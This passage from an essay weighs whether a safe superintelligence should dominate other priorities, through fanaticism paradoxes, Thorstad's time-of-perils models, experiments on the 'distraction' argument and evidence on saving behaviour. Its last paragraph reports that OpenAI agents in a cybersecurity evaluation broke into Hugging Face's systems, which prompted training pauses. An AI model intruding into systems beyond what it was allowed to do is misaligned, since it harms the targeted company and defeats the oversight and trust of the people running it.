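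| Deaths from easily preventable diseases | Money, delivery and political will | Wealth, but no guarantee that it reaches the poor |
| War and oppression | Conflicting interests | Better treaties, or better weapons and surveillance |
| Disagreement about what a good world is | No agreed test of an answer | Arguments that people may reject |

Bostrom's highest acceptable risks depend on a cure for ageing. A trial can show within a few years whether a drug shrinks a tumour, but it would take decades to show directly that a treatment lets people live to 150. Doctors might instead judge treatments by chemical signs of ageing in the blood, if they learned which signs were reliable. People would probably start taking a promising treatment long before anyone had proved that it added a century to their lives.

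Millions of children die each year from diseases that are easy to prevent with existing medical knowledge, so saving them doesn't require new discoveries. Superintelligence could still help by making the world richer. If rich countries kept giving the same small share of their income to global health, a tenfold rise in income would bring ten times as much aid. But these countries could already have prevented many of these deaths at a cost they would hardly have noticed, and they chose to spend the money on other things.

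Oppression is the practical problem that a safe superintelligence seems least likely to solve, because a machine that obeys its owners would also obey a dictator. It could make oppression rarer or permanent, depending on whose intentions it served. A ruler who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an order. MacAskill lists preventing such concentrations of power among the most promising ways to improve the future, and he would also want advanced AI to have good values of its own instead of only accepting correction.

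## Can the size of the prize settle what to do now?

Even if a safe superintelligence would solve most other problems and be followed by an enormous number of good lives, proponents of the dominance claim still need a rule for deciding how to use money and effort today. Their rule is to maximise expected value, which critics say gives absurd advice when the prize is vast and the probability of winning it is tiny. Some critics also argue that making one century safer is worth much less than it seems if other dangerous centuries follow.

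### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of tiny probabilities and vast values, known as fanaticism, in a 2007 blog post called "Pascal's Mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our world to kill so many people that the number couldn't be written out in ordinary digits. He is almost certainly lying. But the expected loss is the probability that he is telling the truth multiplied by the number of victims, which is so large that the product is enormous at any probability a person would normally think of. Someone who maximises expected value should apparently pay. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly wrong but had no satisfactory account of why.

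Bostrom turned the story into a short dialogue in 2009. Its victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness was enough reason to believe in God. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with something better. Whenever Pascal doubts him, the mugger promises more. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in a quadrillion, but a promise of a thousand quadrillion happy days is then still worth a thousand days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet.

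One possible answer is that larger promises are less believable. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. This works fairly well against someone who can name any number he likes, but less well against Bostrom's estimates of the future, because they are based on the number of stars and the energy they give off, which don't depend on anyone's honesty.

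### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use another story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* to show that refusing to be fanatical has costs too. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years at a probability about 0.1% lower, then a thousand years, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

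Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and hardly changes the odds, so it looks like an excellent deal, but making all of them looks foolish. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

Someone who follows a reckless theory makes every swap. She would give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. Maximising expected value leads to this whenever value has no upper limit. The last ticket is worth about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ years in expectation, compared with one year for the first.

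A timid person stops accepting swaps at some point. Suppose she values *x* extra years at *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She makes six swaps, which bring her to a million years at 99.4%, and then turns down ten million years at 99.3%. She would turn down any number of years at that probability. A million years already give her 99.9% of the greatest possible value, so no number of additional years can make up for another tenth of a percentage point of risk.

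If her preferences are non-transitive, she can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the original to the last. After 50,000 swaps, she would gladly trade the final ticket for one certain year and then be willing to start again. If the devil charged a small fee for each swap, she could keep paying forever without gaining anything.

The only three options are to be timid, to be reckless, or to deny that a series of improvements must leave a person better off. Anyone who is not timid will accept some series of trades, each offering slightly worse odds of a larger reward, until the odds are arbitrarily low. If she also thinks that a series of improvements must leave her better off, she has to prefer the final gamble to the first, which makes her reckless.

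### Is fanaticism the least bad option?

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in a 2022 paper, *In Defence of Fanaticism*. He compares giving $2,000 to a malaria charity, which would certainly prevent one death, with giving it to a speculative physics project, which would almost certainly achieve nothing but has a tiny chance of letting a future civilisation create an immense number of good lives. However small the chance, expected value favours the physics project if the number of lives is large enough. Wilkinson argues that we should accept this because the alternatives are worse.

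Most of his case is about the problems with saying no. Someone who rejects every gamble of this kind must either give up transitivity or refuse even extremely generous trades between probability and value. She may also have to choose an option she knows she would reject if she learned more about some distant part of history, no matter what she learned.

Beckstead and Thomas raise similar objections to timidity. If value has an upper limit and wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be so close to the limit that ending extreme poverty would add almost nothing. They also imagine a coin toss between 10¹⁰ years of happiness and an hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years of happiness is nearly as good as a life can get, a timid person would not exchange this toss for one between 10⁸⁰ years of happiness and an hour and one second of misery, so she would give up a 50%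 chance of a far longer happy life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

They also find recklessness troubling. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless player would therefore refuse to trade the gamble for any prize it could give her. Whatever she won, she would want to hand it back and play again.

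Another, more serious problem for the dominance claim is that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, as Beckstead and Thomas show. Bostrom's 10⁵² lives are a finite reward. If there were one chance in a trillion that some religious practice led to eternal life in heaven, a reckless person would have to put that practice ahead of a safe superintelligence, unless superintelligence gave a better chance of an infinite reward. So a proponent who accepts fanaticism to defend the dominance claim may have to put something else ahead of safe superintelligence.

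The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel refuses to choose between these theories. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that people can do without formal decision theory when it leads to paradox or bad results, as they did for almost all of human history. This lets someone decline the devil's later offers without a theory of exactly where to stop. It also weakens the dominance claim, because someone who drops the rule when values are huge can't then use it to prove that one cause outweighs everything else.

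### "More than 10%"

Many people who work on AI safety think this debate has little to do with them, because the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade. He also said that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that he gave the figure as his personal view, not the company's, and described the risk from current models as low.

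Hubinger was writing after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some of them sound calmer in the press than in private. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that sceptics think AI companies use such warnings to make their products seem all-powerful.

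Money doesn't explain Coxon's own warning well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. This makes him more believable, but he could be sincere and still wrong. Hubinger's 10% is a well-informed person's judgement, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate such a figure. Even if the true figure were 1%, it would be far higher than the mugger's one in a quadrillion.

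Even if the danger is 10%, one person's chance of preventing it may be far smaller. Suppose that 10,000 people work on safety for ten years and together cut the risk from 10% to 9%, an average reduction of one in a million per person. A single donation or a minor regulation might do far less. Someone who puts this work ahead of every other use of her time could therefore be betting on a tiny chance that her own work prevents a disaster, even if the disaster itself is likely.

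Acting on a one-in-a-million chance is not fanatical by ordinary standards. Drivers wear seat belts on short trips when the chance of a fatal crash is lower than that, and people vote in elections that a single vote is very unlikely to decide. It also seems reasonable to judge each person's contribution by what the whole group achieves. If the 10,000 researchers together have a good chance of success, it would be odd for all of them to quit because each one's contribution is small.

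Another difference is that statisticians have counted crashes and know roughly how many deaths seat belts prevent, while nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk of extinction. The charge of fanaticism is fair only when people have no evidence that their joint effort will noticeably change the odds and rely instead on the prize being so large that any change would justify the effort. Bostrom's calculation is an example, since it uses a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

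### Why a safer century may be worth only a fraction of a century

Thorstad raises a different problem in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts expected value and the impersonal view for the sake of argument, and asks how much making this century safer is worth if later centuries are dangerous too.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The risk of extinction is also the same in every century, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is then 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

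*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, because humanity probably won't last long. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave the later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *f* × *r*. If humanity does survive it, the gain is this century's value, *v*, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

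*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The value of the cut doesn't depend on the size of the risk, because *r* cancels out. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points and survival is worth 5*v*, so the cut is worth 0.1*v*, or a tenth of the value of one century. If *r* is 2%, the chance rises by 0.2 points and survival is worth 50*v*, so the cut is again worth 0.1*v*. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than the value of one century.

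A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal, perhaps a billion lives, but it is not astronomical, and small reductions in risk are worth little. Thorstad gives the example of an action that reduces this century's risk by one trillionth. If ten billion people live in a century, the action is worth about a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

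He also shows that more generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last, so that the second is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, the same 10% cut is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. If people could cut the risk by 10% in every future century at once, that would be worth five ninths of *v*. All these figures would be much higher if the risk were lower. If value grew with the square of time and the risk were 0.2% per century, the 10% cut would be worth 49,950*v*.

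Most people expect the opposite, since a greater danger usually deserves more effort. Thorstad explains it by comparing two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for this weekend and the other for this year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend, because a long life follows. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does about today's danger, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

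### A time of perils that superintelligence ends

The argument can avoid this problem by supposing that humanity's position is like the dangerous weekend. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The phrase goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves but only some learn to control this power.

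Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century is now worth *v* + 999*v*, or 1,000*v*. A 10% cut still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it is worth 20*v*, two hundred times as much as before. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the later risk is *s*, the cut is worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

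The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is never more than *v*. Whether the total is large depends almost entirely on the part after it. That part shrinks quickly as the period gets longer, because an action that saves humanity this century has no long-term benefit if something else destroys humanity in the next. The table uses this formula with *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%.

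| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

The good singularity argument therefore works only if the perils end soon and the world then becomes extremely safe. Bostrom's most cautious estimate assumed that humanity would last a billion years, or ten million centuries. To expect that, people would have to believe that the risk per century will fall from roughly 20% to about one in ten million.

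Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing existential risk far below leading estimates. One error is confusing the risk over the whole future with the risk in a single century. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century must be below two in a million. Adding even that much to humanity's chance of lasting so long therefore means helping to keep the risk that low for ten million centuries.

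In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them all too weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser. He agrees that it may cooperate better, but a government that already answers for 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as many to protect if the whole world united, and he thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that. The second is that people will spend more on safety as they get richer, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued with an economic model in 2020. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame new technology, and that it assumes society spends its resources in the best way. The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 this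 century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Superintelligence is a fourth possible reason, which Thorstad leaves aside as too large a subject for the paper. It has some advantages over the other three. A safe superintelligence could work directly on the man-made dangers, for example by detecting a new virus and designing a vaccine within days. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today will still be guarding against disaster in millions of years, but a superintelligence could last that long because a machine can copy its goals exactly and check the copies against each other for errors, which no government can do with its successors.

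Proponents also suggest that a single authority with superintelligent help could prevent anyone from building a weapon that would destroy the world. This is probably the most direct way to bring the risk close to zero, but if the authority turned out to be cruel or mistaken, nobody could remove it, and a permanent dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe. If power stayed divided among many governments and companies, each would have its own superintelligence, which could invent new weapons as well as new defences. Pessimists believe the risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves, so they need a reason to think that much more powerful technology will lower it.

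The evidence for this step consists of plausible mechanisms that no one has seen work. Still, the step gives AI a better claim to priority than some other dangers. Preventing a nuclear war this century would leave the weapons in place for the next, so on Thorstad's model the benefit might be close to *f* × *v*. A safe transition to superintelligence might remove most of the later danger too, but only if the transition happens. A ban that kept superintelligence from being built for a hundred years would prevent one cause of extinction but leave humanity in the time of perils.

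A proponent may answer that she does not need to be sure. If the later risk fell to one in ten million, the 10% cut would be worth about 200,000*v*. With a 1% chance that superintelligence lowers the risk that far, the cut would still be worth about 2,000*v*. This answer is reasonable if the 1% has some support. But if she would say the same at one in a million or one in a billion, she is again relying on a tiny probability of an enormous value, and she is still open to the charge of fanaticism even if she assumes a time of perils.

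### Limits on value and doubts about morality

The most natural defence against fanaticism is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose that a century contains ten billion lives and that no future can be worth more than a thousand such centuries. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth at most 100,000 lives, compared with the 100 million in Bostrom's most cautious estimate. A large health programme could compete with that. But cutting the risk by a whole percentage point would still be worth up to ten centuries of human life. Such a limit therefore defeats arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but does little to weaken the case for work that can substantially change the odds.

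The limit itself is hard to defend. Beckstead and Thomas think it is more plausible for happiness than for suffering, since another year of agony seems just as bad however much agony there has already been. They also reject the simpler idea of ignoring any probability below some threshold. On the best version of that idea they can find, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life. A threshold of one in 100,000 would also let each of the 10,000 safety researchers ignore her own effect on the odds, although together they lower the risk by a full percentage point.

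Most people are unsure which of these views is right. The usual proposal is to weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and then maximise the expected result. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the future can be worth at most a thousand centuries and 1% confident that it could be worth ten million. The weighted average is about 101,000 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from the theory she thinks is probably false. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that anyone who uses this method and gives recklessness any chance of being right must act recklessly.

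Bostrom has suggested a moral parliament, which avoids this by giving each theory delegates in proportion to its probability and having the delegates bargain. Someone with 30% confidence in the impersonal view might then devote about 30% of her giving to the far future and the rest to people alive now. Existential risk would be one of her largest causes, but not the only one. Philosophers have not agreed on which method is right, so the dominance claim remains unsettled even for people who find the impersonal view fairly convincing.

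### When the stakes are the same on both sides

People also can't work out from the size of the prize which actions make it more likely. In Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe that if they don't build superintelligence first, someone less careful will. He calls this a "hubristic gamble". He wants the American companies to agree to slow down, and thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models.

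Coxon and his former colleagues agree that everyone's life is at stake, but they reach opposite conclusions about what to do. Suppose that when a careful company joins the race, its better methods lower the risk by two percentage points, but the extra competition raises it by one to three. The net effect could be anywhere from a point better to a point worse. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² lives makes it more important to know whether the company raises or lowers the risk, but doesn't help us find out.

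This happens with other dangers too. *High risk, low reward* reports that leading pessimists oppose research into deflecting asteroids because they think the greater danger is that people could use the same technology to send one towards the Earth. Small actions are even harder to judge. If an action has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only one in fifty million. If the true chance of lowering the risk were slightly under 50%, the action would be harmful on average.

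Proponents can reply that uncertainty is a reason for research, and that some steps, such as testing models more carefully before release, are fairly likely to help. That seems right, but health workers don't need to settle questions like these before they vaccinate a child, and the chance that safety work does harm should count against it when the two are compared.

### High priority without priority over everything

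The case for taking the danger seriously can rest on the people alive today, without assuming 10⁵² future lives or a time of perils. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 10% chance that AI kills all of them within a decade amounts to 800 million expected deaths. That is more than the roughly 620 million deaths from all causes over ten years at the present rate of 170,000 a day. Even a 1% chance would amount to 80 million. Thorstad sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction, and he allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

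Whether a programme beats the alternatives then depends on its cost and effect. Suppose a good health programme saves a life for $5,000, so $10 billion would save two million people. Spending the same sum on AI safety would save as many people in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points. If the first $10 billion lowered the risk by half a point, it would save 40 million lives in expectation, and governments should fund it. If researchers then ran short of good ideas and a later $10 billion lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, saving 800,000 lives in expectation, health would be the better use of the money.

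Counting future generations would strengthen the case for safety, but how much depends on how long the perils last and whether value has a limit. On Thorstad's constant-risk model, the first $10 billion would be worth half a percentage point multiplied by *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century. At a risk of 10%, that is a twentieth of a century's value. If the risk then fell permanently to 0.1%, the same spending would be worth five centuries. A proponent who ranks safety above all other concerns combined would have to show that even the last dollar spent on it did more good than it could do anywhere else. She could rank it among the world's most urgent problems by showing only that the danger is real and that the first few billion dollars would noticeably reduce it.

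## Does belief in a singularity change what people neglect?

Many critics think that people who worry about superintelligence pay less attention to the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument, whose supporters include Gebru and Thorstad. Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Thorstad argues that such talk makes companies look responsible and helps political leaders distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

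These are claims about how people behave, so researchers can test them. The answer might differ for ordinary people who read the news, institutions that set policy and award grants, and the few people who plan their lives around superintelligence.

### Doom headlines and everyday worries

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on the general public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed people news headlines and then asked for their views on the dangers and benefits of AI. They recruited 3,000 people in the United States in February 2024, 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom in May, and another 4,800 in the United States in June.

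Hoes and Gilardi compared four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics.

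Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the doom headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
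| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, they could expect three or four P values to fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the values upwards.

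If doom headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes in those ratings are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. The figures from Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

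Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

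The experiments measured how concerned people said they were after reading five headlines. Someone can rate two dangers nine out of ten but still has to divide time and money between them. Years of working among people who think superintelligence outweighs everything else might also affect someone in ways that reading a few headlines doesn't. The participants were members of the public, whereas the critics are mostly worried about executives, officials and donors.

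The experiments also provide more evidence about fear than about hope. Schmidt's remark about the climate relied on the promise that AI would solve the problem, and the closest equivalent in the experiments was the group that read about AI's benefits. The article charts that group's ratings, but the regression results in its main text concern the doom headlines. News of a useful new capability is also much more modest than a promise to end disease and poverty. No one appears to have published a similar experiment with utopian messages or with committed believers.

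Warnings about existential risk from AI may also be too weak to draw much attention away from other concerns. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test didn't measure whether one worry displaced another. But a message that moves few people could still matter a great deal if those few run companies or foundations.

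### Attention and money after 2023

Existential risk from AI became a mainstream subject in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, and in May leading scientists and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If this attention had crowded out concern about present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen in the following months.

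Interest in other AI concerns mostly rose. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright increased, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons declined. In a regression that controlled for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. There was no clear effect in either direction for most other topics. Several prominent critics of the AI industry also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

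Grants to organisations that work on present harms also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

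Policy was more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed to handle the issues in the fourth.

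None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had appeared only a few months earlier and increased interest in all AI topics, so present harms could have received more attention but a smaller share of the total. Suppose funding for work on all AI risks rose from $100 million to $400 million, and the part for present harms from $50 million to $100 million. Campaigners against those harms would have twice as much money, but their share would have fallen from half to a quarter. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 awards were probably in preparation before the spring.

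The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument, but has since said he was wrong about both public opinion and policy. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together. By contrast, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulation. That seems right, because a minister can leave an issue off an agenda without anyone becoming less worried about it.

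### Retirement, college and children

Personal decisions are a stronger test of belief than survey answers, because believers lose something if they are wrong. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, used such a test with followers of Harold Camping, a Christian radio host who had announced that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. In the weeks beforehand, they offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Anyone who expected the Rapture would have no use for money after that date.

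Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred the $5, even to $500 in four weeks. Ordinary impatience aside, someone who chooses that way must think there is less than a 1% chance that money will still be useful by then. Seventh-day Adventists, who share much of the same theology but attached no importance to the date, chose much as people usually do in laboratory studies. The choices were private, so the followers had little reason to pretend to more faith than they had.

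The experiment shows that belief in a coming transformation can change what people do with money, but believing in a firm date a few weeks away is very different from spreading probability over decades. Nobody seems to have offered people who expect a singularity a similar choice, such as $100 now or $1,000 in 2040, so the evidence about them is anecdotal.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 50%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects humanity to be gone by the time he would retire, according to Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, which draws on reporting by The Atlantic.

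Hendrycks had given a less fatalistic reason two years earlier. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he said he kept money out of his retirement account so that he could reach it in a catastrophe, which suggests he expected to survive and need cash. The same report describes Joshua Clymer, who took a gap year from Columbia University to work on AI safety and did not expect to go back. He thought most jobs would probably disappear within two decades. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon had stopped saving for their children's college and were planning an expensive holiday.

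Decisions about children vary more. One LessWrong writer, who thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, no longer expects to raise a family. In *would you have a baby in 2024*, a discussion on the same forum, a parent of four said that AI risk would not be a reason to decide against children. Another participant thought people working on alignment might have reason to hesitate because children would leave them less time for that work.

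These stories show that some people act on the belief, but not how many do. Reporters look for striking cases, so they are less likely to write about someone who expects superintelligence but still pays into a pension. Most of the people described also fear extinction or mass unemployment, which makes it hard to tell how much the hope of a good singularity influenced them. Clymer might have wanted to leave university anyway and cited a forecast about AI because it was the easiest reason to explain.

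The anecdotes also don't quite match the critics' prediction. The Korineks decided to spend more on the present rather than sacrifice it for a distant utopia. All these people discount the part of an ordinary life that is more than about ten years away. Someone who expects the world to end or be transformed by 2035 has little reason to plan for 2060, but she still has reason to care about the air pollution that makes her neighbours ill today.

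If this pattern is general, belief in a near singularity would mostly reduce concern about problems that build up slowly, such as climate change, public debt and poverty in old age. Schmidt's preference for betting on AI and Musk's advice about retirement both fit this pattern. The pollution in Boxtown would need another explanation, such as haste or residents' low political influence.

### Do expectations about AI change saving?

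The nearest thing to a representative survey on this question is about fear of losing jobs to AI. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* uses a national survey of American household heads from December 2024 and December 2025. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, workers who feared losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year.

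This is surprising at first, because people who expect to lose income usually have a reason to save more while they can. One possible explanation is that expectations about AI make people give up on the future. But the worried workers may already have been short of money or expected to be soon. In 2025, other things being equal, people who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before were about twice as likely as people worried about AI to expect to save less. The survey had no question about whether people expected a singularity.

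Bond markets offer a broader but more indirect test. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) sets out the reasoning: saving matters less if the future holds complete abundance, or if nobody will be alive to spend the money. If many investors came to expect either, they would save less, and governments would have to offer higher interest to borrow from them. In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly

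*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *p*.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the yearly growth they expect in consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction or of such plenty that savings become useless. If *θ* is 2 and investors start to expect growth of 5% a year instead of 2%, the interest rate should rise by six percentage points. If they raise their estimate of *p* by one percentage point, the interest rate should rise by one point.

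*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

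Taken at face value, the simple theory implies that each release made investors less hopeful about growth or less inclined to expect an extreme outcome. With *θ* at 2, the average fall in yields corresponds to a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or 0.1 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, AI might enrich wealthy households that save much of their income, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In either case, yields could fall even while people expected faster growth.

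The result suggests that news about AI affects how investors value the future, but it doesn't support the idea that investors as a whole are giving up on saving. A minority still could be, because a few thousand believers emptying their pension accounts would have no visible effect on one of the world's largest markets. The result also reflects only news that arrives around releases, so it could miss a belief that spreads over several years and influences saving without causing a jump on any particular date.

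### Giving up speed for safety

The critics worry most about the people who build AI, and in 2026 some of them did slow down. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

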